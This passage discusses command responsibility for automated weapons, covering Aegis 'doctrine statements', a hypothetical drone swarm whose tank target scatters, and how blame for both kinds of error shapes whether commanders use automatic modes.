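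Commanders may not fully understand the settings either. Aegis follows "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules that a ship's commander can set. Montgomery quotes a Navy engineer who noted in 1987 that a ship might have as many as 75 of them, with no simple way to understand their combined effect. Holding a captain responsible for an unforeseeable interaction between those rules would only shift misplaced blame from the operator to the captain. The Navy and its contractors would have to test the combinations and tell the captain what they found.

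Newer weapons make it harder to say what a commander has approved. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for the tanks individually and break the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. An order could settle part of this by stating when the approval expires.

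Senior commanders would also have to answer for both kinds of error. If they faced blame only for shooting down friendly aircraft, they could protect themselves by keeping every system in manual mode and leaving the crews to deal with the missiles. The Air Force ran a similar risk in 2003 when it took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own.
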